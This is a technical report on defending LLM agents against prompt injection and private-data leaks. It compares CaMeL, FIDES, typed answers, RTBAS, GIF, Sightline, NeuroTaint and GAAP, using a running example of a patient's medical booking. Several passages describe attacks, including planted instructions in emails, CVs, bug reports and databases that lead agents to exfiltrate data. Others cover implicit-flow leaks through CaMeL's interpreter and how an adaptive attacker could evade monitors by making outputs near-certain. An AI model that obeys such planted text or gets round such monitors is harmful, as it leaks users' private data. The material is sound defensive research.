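Some tasks require the planning model to learn something about hidden data. In an example by Costa and colleagues, a user wants a calendar entry if one of the three latest emails asks for a meeting. The planning model has to know whether any of them does, but it doesn't have to read the emails. The software can get this information from the quarantined model as a *typed answer*, using constrained decoding, which restricts a model's output to a given format.

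A yes/no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice among *n* options carries at most log₂(*n*) bits. FIDES records the answer's type in its label. A rule can then accept an untrusted yes/no answer before a consequential call and still reject untrusted free text, because one bit is too small to hold an instruction. In the meeting task, the planning model reads the yes/no answer. If it is "yes", a second query extracts the details into another variable, which goes to the calendar tool without the planning model reading it.

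Costa and colleagues designed typed labels but didn't test them. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025), Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues built and tested three agents around typed answers. Their quarantined models may return whole numbers, decimals, yes/no values, choices from a fixed list, and short lists of these.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, without → with typed answers | Successful attacks, without → with typed answers |
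|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Scheduling meetings by email | GPT-4o | 90% → 91% | 63% → 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% → 45% | 98.9% → 0% |

The scheduling agent resembles Ana's assistant. Its quarantined model turns the other person's emails into a list of suggested times, each from a fixed set of slots, and puts the meeting's description in a variable. The planning model sees the user's calendar and the list of times. In the attack, the other person replied asking for a week of calendar data with every event's description. The undefended agent revealed private details in 63 of 100 email threads.

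Typed answers omit nothing important here because a time slot contains everything the next step needs, but they leave out much of a bug report. The quarantined model could pass on a category of bug, a file's number in an index and some line numbers, but not the reporter's explanation of what went wrong. Jacob and colleagues also needed considerable testing to find a set of fields that worked for this agent.

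An answer with the right type can still be false. A hostile product review can't make the shopping agent run a command, but it can get the quarantined model to rate the product 0 out of 10. The agent takes the median rating across all reviews, which limits the effect of any one review.

Typed answers are less effective at protecting secrets than at blocking untrusted instructions. One bit is too small to hold an instruction, but it can reveal a whole secret, such as whether Ana's test came back positive. Ten yes/no answers about her letter can together single out one of 1,024 diagnoses, but the label doesn't reflect that total because the join of ten yes/no types is still "yes/no". A single whole-number answer with no upper limit could encode the entire letter.

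### Ana's booking, call by call

For Ana's booking, CaMeL's planning model might write the following program, in which `ask` sends a question and some data to the quarantined model.

```
letter   = read_letter()
calendar = read_calendar(weeks=8)
slots    = ask("Three free slots before the deadline?", letter, calendar)
send_mail(clinic, slots)
mail     = wait_for_mail()
choice   = ask("Which did the clinic accept: 1, 2, 3, none?", mail, slots)
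if choice == none:
    show(Ana, mail)
else:
    add_event(slots[choice], "Appointment")
    send_mail(employer, "I will be out on " + slots[choice])
```

FIDES would make the same calls one at a time. The table assumes that every outgoing call has to pass the reader rule.

| Call | Permitted readers of the data | CaMeL | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the letter | {Ana, clinic} | Interpreter holds it | Goes into #letter |
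| 2. Read the calendar | {Ana, clinic, employer} | Interpreter holds it | Goes into #calendar |
| 3. Find three free slots | {Ana, clinic} | Interpreter holds them | Go into #slots |
| 4. Email the slots to the clinic | {Ana, clinic} | Allowed | Allowed |
| 5. Read incoming mail | {Ana}, untrusted | Interpreter holds it | Goes into #mail |
| 6. Ask which slot the clinic accepted | {Ana}, untrusted, 2 bits | Selects a branch | Planning model opens the answer |
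| 7. Enter the slot in the calendar | {Ana}, untrusted | Ana must approve | Needs a rule for time slots |
| 8. Email the day to the employer | {Ana}, untrusted | Ana must approve | Needs a rule for time slots |

The first four calls go through because the clinic may read both the letter and the calendar. The planning model requests eight weeks of calendar data, a number it chose itself. If it had taken the number from the letter, FIDES would also have put the letter's label on the calendar data, because a tool's result gets the join of the labels on its arguments.

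The fifth call returns the stranger's message, which only the quarantined model reads. His request for a copy of the letter has no effect, because that model has no tools and the planning model never receives his text. He can still influence the answer to the sixth call. If he writes that the clinic has moved the appointment, the quarantined model may pick the wrong slot, and Ana will turn up on the wrong day. Neither design prevents this by itself, but a mail tool that returned only messages from the clinic's verified address would.

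The last two calls conflict with Ana's grants because the chosen slot depends on incoming mail. Variables help with label creep, but they don't help here because the date really does come from her mail, so someone has to declassify it. CaMeL can ask Ana, while FIDES could apply a prewritten rule that a time slot may go into the calendar and to her employer.

Eight weeks of five working days, with 16 half-hour slots a day, give 640 options, so the choice of slot can carry at most log₂(640) ≈ 9.3 bits. That is too little to spell out a diagnosis, but enough to identify one in a list of 640. The program prevents this leak by giving each question only the data it needs. In the sixth call, the quarantined model receives the mail and the slots but not the letter, so the stranger's message cannot get it to encode the diagnosis in its choice of slot.

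Variables do make it possible to send the email about Tuesday at three, which depends only on the calendar. CaMeL can send it from anywhere in the program outside the `if`. Inside the `if`, the interpreter treats every call as dependent on the clinic's answer. FIDES can send the email freely until the planning model reads that answer. After that, it can send the email only if the rules allow a call to depend on two bits of information from the answer.

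If the clinic rejects all three slots, CaMeL runs the branch for that case and hands the matter back to Ana. FIDES can change its plan, because its planning model can read the answer "none" and choose new calls, such as asking the quarantined model which day the clinic suggests. It still can't include that day in a reply to the clinic without an exception, since the day came from incoming mail.

### FIDES on AgentDojo

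On AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, Costa and colleagues decided what to hide based only on whether data was untrusted, not whether it was private, so the results mainly concern prompt injection. Without rules, 152 attacks succeeded against the plain GPT-4o agent, and hiding untrusted data in variables reduced that to 21. Those 21 succeeded because the planning model could still open a hostile variable and act on its contents. With the rules on, no attacks succeeded against either FIDES or the plain agent.

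These counts exclude some cases that AgentDojo scores as successes. In one, an attack gets the agent to describe a hotel as gorgeous and worth a visit. The researchers left it out because it changes the agent's words but not its actions, and FIDES doesn't try to stop it.

The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked it, averaged over five runs. The last column gives the share of tasks for which the researchers judged that an agent could decide the sequence of calls without reading untrusted content.

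| Suite (tasks) | Plain, no rules | Plain, rules | FIDES, no rules | FIDES, rules | FIDES with o1, rules | Plan can be fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office (40) | 75% | 37% | 64% | 59% | 65% | 95% |
| Travel (20) | 70% | 73% | 50% | 41% | 68% | 90% |
| Banking (16) | 99% | 38% | 65% | 53% | 56% | 56% |
| Slack (21) | 93% | 20% | 64% | 48% | 54% | 57% |

Averaged over the four suites, FIDES with GPT-4o completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the plain agent under the same rules. With o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, the gain was 16 points. Without any rules, the plain agent completed about 84% of tasks with either model, which was 34 points more than FIDES with GPT-4o and 23 points more with o1. Both models date from 2024, several generations ago, so these results are weak evidence of how well a current model would handle variables.

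A better model can't remove the whole loss, because in 20 of the 97 tasks the next step depends on untrusted content. One banking task, for example, asks the agent to read a file and do what it says. Once the planning model opens the file, the context is untrusted, and the rules block the payment because they can't distinguish a landlord's payment instructions from an attacker's. In banking and Slack, o1 already came within three percentage points of the share of tasks that an agent can plan in advance, so the room for improvement is in the office and travel suites.

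GPT-4o caused many of the other failures. It mixed up variable names, used the quarantined model in some tasks but not in similar ones, and in one Slack task fetched a list of channels it didn't need, which made the context untrusted. Prudentia, a later agent from largely the same group, gives the planning model the labels and rules that apply. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* reports that Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human approval.

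Agents completed some tasks by luck. In one, the user asked the agent to change the password if it found a suspicious transaction. GPT-4o judged the transactions by their amounts alone, without opening the descriptions, so the context stayed trusted and the change was allowed. A simpler agent, which could neither open variables nor query them, completed 43% of travel tasks with GPT-4o and 2% with o1, although every travel task requires reading hidden text. With GPT-4o, it completed some of them by guessing the right hotel without seeing the reviews.

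### What CaMeL costs

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark", but two attacks succeeded in their evaluation, according to Garby and colleagues. One replaced a document whose payment instructions the user had told the agent to follow. CaMeL's designers consider this attack outside the system's scope. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's text matching counted the quotation as a successful attack.

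Garby and colleagues then ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two newer models. Without its label rules, it completed 67% of runs with GPT-5.2 and 71% with MiMo-v2.5. With the rules on, it completed 37.5% with both, and no attack succeeded in any run that finished. Banking is a hard test for this design because it has the largest share of tasks that depend on untrusted content. But *SecureClaw* (2026) found a similarly low completion rate with an adapted version of CaMeL on all four suites. It completed 29 of 97 tasks, and none of 629 attacks succeeded. SecureClaw's own system, which keeps the ordinary loop, completed 59 tasks but didn't stop every attack.

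Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off the label rules to measure how much task completion falls just because the planning model can't see the data. They used AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which one agent delegates professional tasks to four others, and excluded 29 tasks that no agent could complete as written. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Stronger models evidently write better programs for data they can't see, but no program can make a data flow permissible if the label rules forbid it.

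Without the rules, CaMeL's protection can also fail completely. When Garby and colleagues asked CaMeL to follow a file's instructions precisely, the planning model wrote a program with a branch for every tool. Whoever wrote the file could then call any of those tools without adding a step to the plan.

The rules rely on the interpreter to label every value correctly, and Garby and colleagues found cases where it doesn't. Suppose a program starts with two public variables, *tmp* and *rich*, both true. If the account balance is high, it sets *tmp* to false. Then, if *tmp* is still true, it sets *rich* to false. So *rich* ends up true exactly when the balance is high. But when the balance is high, the program skips the line that changes *rich*, so the interpreter never marks *rich* as secret, and an email that depends on it goes out. Denning described this kind of leak in the 1970s. Garby and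 colleagues also found that untrusted values became trusted when a program inserted them into longer text.

Writing the whole program in advance gets harder as tasks get longer. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) compared the programs CaMeL wrote for AgentDojo with those an adapted version wrote for operating a computer through its screen. The AgentDojo programs averaged about 5 tool calls and 4 branches. The computer-use programs, which have to account for every window that might appear, averaged about 41 calls and 40 branches.

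### When one CaMeL agent calls another

Splitting a job among several agents can undo CaMeL's protection. In an experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to send the data to an outside address. Another agent sent messages. All three agents ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 and no label rules.

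The planted text didn't affect the first two agents, whose planning models never read it. But the coordinating agent's program put the summary into a request, "Send this summary to Julie via Slack", and passed it to the messaging agent, which treats requests as trusted. The messaging agent's planning model read the planted instruction and wrote a program with an extra step that emailed the data to the attacker.

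Peters-Gill and colleagues prevent this by giving each call between agents two channels, which the interpreter keeps separate. One carries the instruction, which may not depend on any tool's output, and the other carries everything else in variables that keep their labels. In their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with the two channels. On AssetOpsBench, the two channels lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average. If Ana's booking ran as three CaMeL sessions, the messages between them would need the same separation.

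### The version in Microsoft's Agent Framework

In May 2026 Microsoft released its version of FIDES for Python agents as an experimental part of Agent Framework. Its example is an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. A stranger files a report that ends with an instruction to open the project's secrets file and post the contents as a comment.

By default, the framework replaces an untrusted result with a variable's name. The planning model can learn the report's contents only by querying a quarantined model or by opening the variable with a tool that records the access. Developers can turn this hiding off. If they do, the planning model reads the stranger's instruction and may follow it and open the secrets file, but the framework still blocks the comment because the file is private and the comment tool accepts only public data.

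The framework can't work out a project's rules by itself. Besides the labels on each tool's data and the maximum confidentiality level for each outgoing tool, developers have to declare, according to Microsoft's documentation:

- which tools must not run in an untrusted context, such as one that writes files
- which tools may run even in an untrusted context, such as the one that reads bug reports
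- which model to use as the quarantined model

If they leave out the last of these, the quarantined model's tool returns placeholder text, so the planning model can read a hidden result only by opening the variable. Microsoft suggests using a cheaper model for the quarantined role. The quarantined model answers one question at a time and can't ask a follow-up. When a call breaks a rule, the framework blocks it and returns an error, or asks the user for approval if the developer has enabled that setting. It logs both.

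The framework decides whether to hide data based only on its trust label. That works for the bug reports, which are untrusted and often public, but Ana's health folder is trusted and private. If her assistant ran on this framework with her labels, the stranger's message would go into a variable, while the clinic's letter would go straight into the planning model's context and make it private for the rest of the run. A developer could hide the letter by marking the health folder as untrusted, but the three slots the quarantined model finds in it would then be untrusted too, and a mail tool that refuses untrusted data would no longer send them to the clinic.

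## Estimating which source shaped an output

Hiding text from the planning model doesn't help when the model has to read it. If Ana asks her assistant to do what a letter says, the letter enters the context, and its label goes on everything the assistant writes afterwards. The alternative, *permissive propagation*, lets the model read everything, estimates which inputs shaped each output, and keeps only the labels of those inputs.

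This would unblock Ana's email to her employer, "I am away on Tuesday at three", because the email would keep only the calendar's label, even with her health folder and incoming mail in the context. But if the software also kept only the calendar's label on an email that hints at her diagnosis, that email would go out too. Failing to identify a source that shaped the output is called a *miss*.

### Re-running the model with fewer inputs

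*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar et al., 2024) proposes searching for the smallest set of inputs from which the model still produces a similar output, then giving the output only the labels of that set. For Ana's email, the software would run the model on just her request and the calendar, get much the same sentence, and drop the other two labels.

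The method compares outputs, so it needs many runs but not the model's weights. Ten documents, for example, have 1,024 possible subsets. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, calculate that even the optimised version, which tests combinations of label levels instead of documents, adds 16 to 64 model calls for four to six levels. They also point out that the method labels only the model's response and has no rule for carrying that label through tool calls.

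Removing one input at a time would take less computation, but it fails when two inputs contain the same fact. If the diagnosis is in both the letter and an email from the clinic, removing either one changes nothing, so both look irrelevant. *Sightline* tested single removals on four models with prompts that contained the same value three times. They scored an AUROC of 54% to 69%, where AUROC is the probability that a source that shaped the output gets a higher score than one that didn't, and 50% is equal to guessing. Searching over subsets of inputs avoids the problem because it also tries removing both copies together.

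### Hiding what a screener judges irrelevant

RTBAS makes its estimate before the model produces the output:

1. A screener reads the whole context and picks out the parts that the next step needs.
2. The software joins the labels of those parts.
3. It blanks out every part of the context whose label is stricter than this join allows.
4. The planning model generates its tool call from what is left.
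5. The software checks the call against the rules for the joined label, and asks the user if the call breaks one.

If the screener overlooks the clinic's letter, the planning model doesn't receive it. The model may then write a worse email, but it can't copy the diagnosis into the email. Zhong and colleagues therefore argue that a screener's mistakes can reduce usefulness but never security.

RTBAS has two screeners. One is a language model that receives the context with numbered markers around each part and lists the parts it classifies as necessary. The other uses *attention*, the weights a model gives earlier tokens when it processes a new one. After the planning model writes a draft, a small open model processes the context and the draft. The software then estimates how strongly each part affected the draft from the small model's attention and gradients. A small neural network turns these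 numbers into a yes or no for each part, and it was right on 81% of held-out examples. Neither screener needs access to the planning model's internals, so RTBAS also works with closed models.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, no attack that violated the rules succeeded. Without attacks, the agent lost 10% of its usefulness with the language-model screener and 7.4% with the attention screener. It did much worse in the Slack environment, completing 22% and 33% of tasks respectively, because many of those tasks require it to read a website and act on the contents. The test skipped every call that needed the user's approval, so the agent would have completed more tasks if a user had approved some of those calls. On the banking tasks, screening roughly doubled the price and the running time, which rose from 4.4 seconds per task to 8.7 or 9.7.

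To test privacy, Zhong and colleagues wrote 37 cases about shopping, payments and flight bookings. Asking the user before every tool call produced needless questions in 11 cases. The language-model screener reduced this to 3 and the attention screener to 6. Each screener also failed to ask in 4 cases where the call needed private data. RTBAS then withholds the data, so a booking would probably fail for lack of a card number. With so few cases, the true rate of this error could be anywhere from about 3% to 25%.

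### Scoring influence with small changes

The remaining methods leave the output as it is and try to measure what went into it. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, start from the fact that a model represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding. They ask how much the probabilities of the model's next token would shift if the embeddings of one passage changed slightly. If they would hardly shift, little information flows from that passage to the output. The score is

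flow = ½ log det(*I* + τ*M*)

where τ is the size of the change, *I* is the identity matrix, and the matrix *M* records how far the output probabilities move for a change in each direction. If no change has any effect, *M* is zero and so is the flow.

In one example, an agent screens applicants for a job that requires five years of experience. A CV showing two years of experience contains a hidden instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000, and the agent follows it. GIF attributes 82 bits of flow to the hidden instruction, 27 to the hiring criteria and 16 to the rest.

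Štorek and colleagues proved in Lean that the score doesn't underestimate the true flow as τ approaches zero. The proof covers only tiny changes to the embeddings, but Ana would want to know the effect of a large one, such as changing "positive" to "negative" in her test result.

GIF runs whenever the agent generates a token that matters, such as part of a recipient's address. It needs gradients, and therefore a model's weights, but a smaller model can stand in for the agent's. Using a model with 0.6 billion parameters to analyse the runs of one with 120 billion changed the quality of the final decisions by less than one percentage point. An exact score would take thousands of passes through the model per token, so GIF estimates the sum of *M*'s diagonal entries, which gives nearly the same ranking.

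GIF was tested with six open models on AgentDojo, on a second prompt-injection benchmark called MSB, and on AgentDAM, which measures privacy leaks in browser tasks. The measure for each run was how many of the 50 highest-scoring tokens in the context belonged to the planted instruction or the private data. The table shows how well this count separated runs with a violation from runs without one.

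| AUROC, average of six models | AgentDojo | MSB | AgentDAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIF | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| RTBAS's attention method, rebuilt by GIF's researchers | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.57 |

These figures overstate how well both methods would work in practice, because a real system doesn't know which sentences in an inbox are the attack. Štorek and colleagues therefore gave the one to three highest-scoring passages to a second model, which decided whether to allow the call. This model did about as well as it did when reading the full record of the run, or somewhat better. On the two injection benchmarks, passing on only the top passage cut token use by 63% to 73%.

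GIF can miss a source's influence when the model is nearly certain of its output. Suppose the clinic's letter recommends time off and the assistant chooses, with almost 100% probability, to open the sick-leave form. A slight change to the letter's embeddings doesn't affect that choice, so the score is close to zero, even though a letter without the recommendation would have led to a different choice. *Sightline* proves that every score of this type has this problem, and gives a toy model in which the score is less than one millionth even though reversing the input reverses the output. Such certainty is common. For one in five outputs, Qwen3-8B left less than 1% of the probability to all other tokens. On the most certain fifth of outputs, GIF's AUROC was between 63% and 75% across four models, though these results rely on *Sightline*'s own extension of GIF to longer outputs.

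### Sightline and its chosen miss rate

Sightline revisits attention, the only operation in a standard language model that moves information from one token to another. If no later token attends to a passage, a slight change to the passage can't affect the output. In practice, models attend at least a little to everything, and the researchers prove that a passage can decide the output even if it receives little attention. Strong attention doesn't guarantee an effect either. So no attention score is enough to prove that a source was irrelevant, and Sightline learns from examples instead.

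The estimator runs the recorded prompt and output through the model once and measures how strongly the output attends to each source in each of the model's attention heads (Qwen3-8B has 1,152). A logistic regression combines these measurements into one score per source. It was trained on examples in which three large language models had judged which inputs the output used. Software then drops the labels of sources that score below a threshold.

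The threshold comes from a technique called conformal prediction. Someone first chooses a tolerable miss rate α and collects *n* independent groups of examples. From each group, the software draws one source that did shape the output. It sorts the *n* scores and sets the threshold at the *k*-th lowest, where

*k* = ⌊α(*n* + 1)⌋

With 999 groups and α = 1%, *k* is 10. If a new case comes from the same distribution as the examples, it is equally likely to land at any rank among them, so its chance of scoring below the threshold is at most 10 in 1,000.

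Sightline was tested on model calls from open-source programs that were not in its training data. With a target miss rate of 1%, it missed about 1% of true flows and removed 44% to 66% of false ones, depending on the model. Sightline needs the model's attention weights, but if the model is closed, running its recorded calls through an open model works about equally well. Recording attention weights during generation slowed Qwen3-8B by about 2%.

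The test closest to Ana's situation used a Qwen3-8B agent under attack on AgentDojo. Sightline removed 50.0% of label creep with a miss rate of 3.9% per episode, against a target of 5%. The next-best method removed 38.3%. GIF and RTBAS's attention method, both rebuilt by the researchers, each removed at most 15.7%. The test was fairly small, with 120 tool-calling steps from 106 episodes, and concerned hostile text rather than private data.

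### Auditing a finished run

NeuroTaint, the system that *Ghost in the Agent* presents, works from an agent's log after the run. It needs the tool calls, their results and the model's intermediate reasoning, but no weights. For each outgoing call, it goes through the untrusted sources that the agent had read by then and looks for traces of them in the call:

1. It adds a random code to source text when the agent reads it, and searches the call for that code.
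2. It looks for shared wording, and raises an alarm if the overlap reaches 15% of the shorter text.
3. It compares the meaning of the two texts, using a small model that turns sentences into embeddings.
4. It repeats the comparison for short chunks of the source, because one hostile paragraph barely changes the overall meaning of a long web page.
5. If it finds nothing, it replaces the source with neutral text such as "No relevant information found" and asks a judge model whether the agent would still have made the call.

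The last step is meant for implicit flows. The paper sometimes describes it as running the agent again, but under the prompt it prints, the judge predicts what the agent would do. A prediction takes less computation than a re-run but is weaker evidence. The audit took a quarter of a second per run on average. The audit can show Ana that her diagnosis reached her employer, but only after the email has been sent.

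NeuroTaint's developers tested it on TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios they built across 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, content from an untrusted source is supposed to reach or trigger an outgoing call. The agents ran on GPT-4.1-mini. The F1 score in the table combines the share of real flows found with the share of alarms that were correct.

| | Flows found (of 200) | False alarms (of 200) | F1 |
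|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 16 | 0.928 |
| FIDES-style baseline | 108 | 106 | 0.522 |

NeuroTaint raised a false alarm in all 14 scenarios where the call was about the same topic as the source but didn't draw on it. Only two of its false alarms came from other scenarios. Ana would see many such false alarms, because her calendar and the clinic's letter are often about the same appointment. A second model can filter the alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 dismissed all 16 false ones, but also 8 of the 187 real flows.

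When the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint found only 55% of the flows. Stronger models ignored many planted instructions, but the benchmark still counted those scenarios as containing flows to be found, so the lower figure doesn't show that NeuroTaint got worse.

### Was the baseline really FIDES?

*Ghost in the Agent* illustrates the baseline's weakness with an agent that reads a poisoned search result. The agent was supposed to run code next, but instead it calls a tool that uploads the user's research to an attacker. According to the paper, such an attack leaves no trace in the call's data, and FIDES misses it because it doesn't track why the model chose that tool.

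FIDES doesn't need to determine why the model chose a tool, because it gives that choice the label of the whole context. Once the search result is in the context, the trust rule blocks the upload. In the paper's example, the call even contains the attacker's web address, copied from the search result. FIDES doesn't stop a call that reveals private data merely by being made, such as opening the sick-leave form.

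The baseline instead looks for known paths from a source tool to an outgoing tool. On four of the 20 frameworks, it raised no alarm in any scenario, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. A tracker that labels the whole context would raise no alarms on an entire framework only if it failed to detect the sources or the outgoing calls there. This suggests a problem with how the researchers connected the baseline to those frameworks.

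A trivial detector that raised an alarm in all 400 scenarios would find all 200 flows, with 200 false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.667. This beats the baseline's 0.522. The original FIDES would probably come close to this detector because, at least within one session, it treats any call as tainted once the agent has read an untrusted source.

The baseline's misses on redirected or triggered calls don't show that FIDES misses them. On false alarms, the baseline probably makes FIDES look better than it is. In the 140 scenarios where the source and the outgoing call both occurred without any flow between them, FIDES would likely have raised even more alarms than the baseline did. NeuroTaint raised one. Its advantage is that it can distinguish these scenarios from real flows, but it missed 13 real flows, most of which joining the whole context would have caught. NeuroTaint and the baseline scored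 almost the same on InjecAgent and ToolEmu, two benchmarks built by other researchers.

### A miss rate over 1,000 episodes

What a miss costs depends on when the method runs and what the software does with the estimate.

| Method | Access it needs | When it runs | If it overlooks a source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running | Repeated runs of the model | After each output | The output loses a label |
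| RTBAS | A judge model, or a small open model | Before each output | The planning model may not see the source, and the task may fail |
| GIF | Gradients, its own or a stand-in's | As the agent generates a call | The judge doesn't see the passage and may allow the call |
| Sightline | Attention weights, its own or a stand-in's | During or after each output | The output loses a label |
| NeuroTaint | The agent's log | After the run | The audit reports no flow |

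Suppose Ana's assistant uses Sightline and has 1,000 episodes in which private data shapes a call. At three a day, that takes about 11 months. If the 3.9% miss rate holds for her data, the software drops a label it should have kept in about 39 episodes. The 5% target would allow 50. Some misses do no harm, because the email was going to the clinic anyway or another strict label still blocks it.

The number of affected episodes could also be higher, since Sightline's rate refers to one flow drawn at random from each episode. If three private facts shape the calls in an episode, and the software misses each with a probability of 3.9% independently of the others, the chance of at least one miss is

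1 − 0.961³ ≈ 11%

or about 110 episodes in 1,000. If the misses tend to happen together, the number is closer to 39.

In return, the software blocks fewer of Ana's emails, though the number doesn't fall by half. Her email about Tuesday has two unnecessary labels, one from the health folder and one from incoming mail, and the software has to remove both before the email can go to her employer. If it independently removes each label with 50% probability, the email goes out one time in four.

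She might prefer a target of one miss in 1,000, which requires at least 999 groups of labelled examples under the threshold formula. With fewer, *k* is zero and the software removes no labels. Sightline's agent test had 106 episodes, and setting aside a fifth of them for evaluation left too few even for a target of 1%.

### An attacker who adapts

Sightline's guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the examples used to set the threshold. A stranger who writes to Ana chooses his own words, so his messages may not resemble those examples. If he also knows how Sightline works, he could test thousands of messages on an open model in place of Ana's and send the one that scores lowest while still influencing the output.

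He might not need to do that. In a separate test on Qwen3-8B, Sightline missed 10.1% of true flows among the most certain fifth of outputs, against a target of 5%. An attacker can aim for such outputs. For example, his message could tell the assistant to end the email to Ana's employer with "Kind regards" if her letter mentions a certain illness and with "Best wishes" if it doesn't. The model would be nearly certain of its choice, and the employer's copy would contain one bit of her medical record. The researchers show that setting a separate threshold for each level of certainty brings every group back to the target, but this only fixes groups that someone has thought of in advance.

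*Sightline* reports that none of the 34 attack calls in its agent test got past a trust rule like that of FIDES. The attacks came from AgentDojo, which predates Sightline, so nobody had designed them to evade it. The sample is also small. Even if one attack call in twelve got through on average, a test of 34 calls would still show none getting through about one time in twenty. An attacker can also try repeatedly. If the software missed 3.9% of hostile messages that the model obeyed, 50 such messages would give the attacker an 86% chance of at least one miss, assuming the misses are independent.

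GIF's proof doesn't help against large, deliberate changes to the text, and an attacker can exploit GIF's blind spot by making the model certain. The judge models in GIF's second stage and in NeuroTaint have a more familiar weakness, which is that the hostile text they read can mislead them.

RTBAS is more robust because its protection doesn't depend on the screener being right. If the stranger's message manipulates the screener into marking it relevant, the label becomes untrusted and the software asks Ana before a consequential call. If the screener marks it irrelevant instead, the message never reaches the planning model. The stranger can still cause some harm by influencing what the screener hides. Suppose Ana says, "Cancel Thursday's appointment unless the clinic has confirmed it." If his message gets the screener to mark all her mail irrelevant, the planning model doesn't receive the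 clinic's confirmation and may cancel the appointment, in a call that the software labels as trusted. Zhong and colleagues' argument doesn't cover this implicit flow, because it applies only to data that reaches the planning model.

A method like Sightline is therefore safest in a context that contains no text from outsiders. Ana's assistant could keep incoming mail in variables, as FIDES does, and use the estimate only to decide whether her health folder shaped an email about her calendar. Her employer would then receive the email about Tuesday more often, and no outsider could cause the estimate's occasional misses.

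## Storing a user's grants across tasks

The labels on Ana's data come from a table of grants that she filled in before her assistant did anything. Few people would write such a table. A phone builds one gradually by asking the user for permission when an app first needs something and saving the answer. Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026) apply the same method to agents in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*.

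GAAP (Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy) runs the agent, usually on the user's own computer, and controls every tool call. Each grant allows or denies sharing one data item, such as a date of birth or a particular file, with one outside party, such as an email address, a web domain or a service. Unlike an Android permission, which controls whether an app can access a resource, a grant controls where the data can go.

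Let *D* be the set of data items in a call's label, and *P* the set of outside parties that receive the call. The call runs only if

grant(*d*, *p*) = allow for every *d* in *D* and every *p* in *P*.

If a stored grant denies any pair, GAAP blocks the call. If a pair has no stored grant, GAAP pauses the agent and asks the user. A call that combines three items and reaches two parties can therefore lead to up to six questions.

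Stanley and colleagues assume an attacker who reads everything the model receives, controls everything the model outputs, and may run some of the services the agent uses. Even this attacker should learn only the private data the user has allowed the model or those services to receive. CaMeL and FIDES need labels that mark untrusted text, and a planning model that behaves well until it reads that text. GAAP needs neither, but it doesn't protect integrity.

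### Two stores on the user's computer

The *private data store* holds facts that many tasks need, such as a name, a passport number or a password. Each value has a key, such as "date of birth". The model receives the list of keys but not the values, and its plan looks up a value by its key. Without this store, the agent would have to search the user's files for a passport number, and the result would carry the label of the file it came from.

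If a plan needs a value that isn't in the store, GAAP asks the user for it and saves it. The user can refuse to create the key, because a key's name can also reveal private information. A key called "insulin dose", for example, would reveal a good deal about the user to the model's operator. An optional search tool can look for missing values in the user's files. It needs permission to send the matching files to the model's operator, and the user has to confirm each value it finds.

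The *permission store* holds the grants. It starts out empty because people use different services, write to different contacts and have different views on privacy. When GAAP prompts the user about a disclosure, the user can allow it, deny it or allow it just once. GAAP saves the answer and applies it to later tasks, unless the user chose to allow the disclosure just once. The user can change or revoke saved answers at any time. Revoking a grant stops future disclosures but can't recall data the recipient already has.

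Stored grants that users can change are still unusual. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 research systems that let individual users set permissions, and only six clearly let them change or revoke a grant later. Prudentia, the successor to FIDES, asks the user to override its rules on each request, while GAAP and IsolateGPT save the user's answer.

The researchers also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action that a permission covered, and they found no way to approve anything in advance. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, the user couldn't withdraw a session's folder access within the app. New sessions started without the access, but an old session still had it when the user reopened it.

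### Annotations for each tool

To apply its rule, GAAP needs information about who receives the data in a call. An email, for example, reaches both the recipient and the company that runs the mail service. GAAP also needs information about which private data the call can return. An airline's website may return a passenger's passport number, but it shouldn't return the account's password.

The standard description of an MCP tool doesn't contain this information, so GAAP uses a separate file of annotations. Stanley and colleagues give these examples:

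| Tool | Outside party | Labels on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | None; needs no grant | The file's path, and anything the agent has written to the file |
| Get a weather forecast | The weather service | Everything in the request |
| Order food | The restaurant | "Order receipt" and the items ordered, but not the username or password |

If a tool has no annotation, GAAP treats its result as if it may contain everything the user has ever disclosed to that service. This is safe, but the user has to answer more questions.

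### Running a plan and writing the next one

GAAP doesn't let the model call tools directly. A task runs like this:

1. GAAP sends the model the user's request, the list of tools and the keys in the private data store.
2. The model writes a plan in a small language with lookups, tool calls and branches.
3. GAAP's interpreter runs the plan. It labels each looked-up value with its key and each tool result with a description of the call, and it passes these labels on to anything the plan derives from them.
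4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the grants for every pair of an item and a party.
5. If the model has to see a result before it can continue, the plan sends that result to the model, which writes a new plan.

The earlier prototype had the model write Python, which an analysis tool then searched for flows of private data. A plan in the special-purpose language is shorter, and a simple interpreter can track its labels.

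The last step lets GAAP handle tasks that CaMeL can't plan in advance, such as "do what this file says". The model first writes a plan that reads the file. GAAP then asks the user whether the model may see it, and the model writes a second plan based on the contents. Every tool call in the second plan carries the file's label, because the file may have influenced any of them. If the second plan sends another result to the model, the next plan carries that result's label as well.

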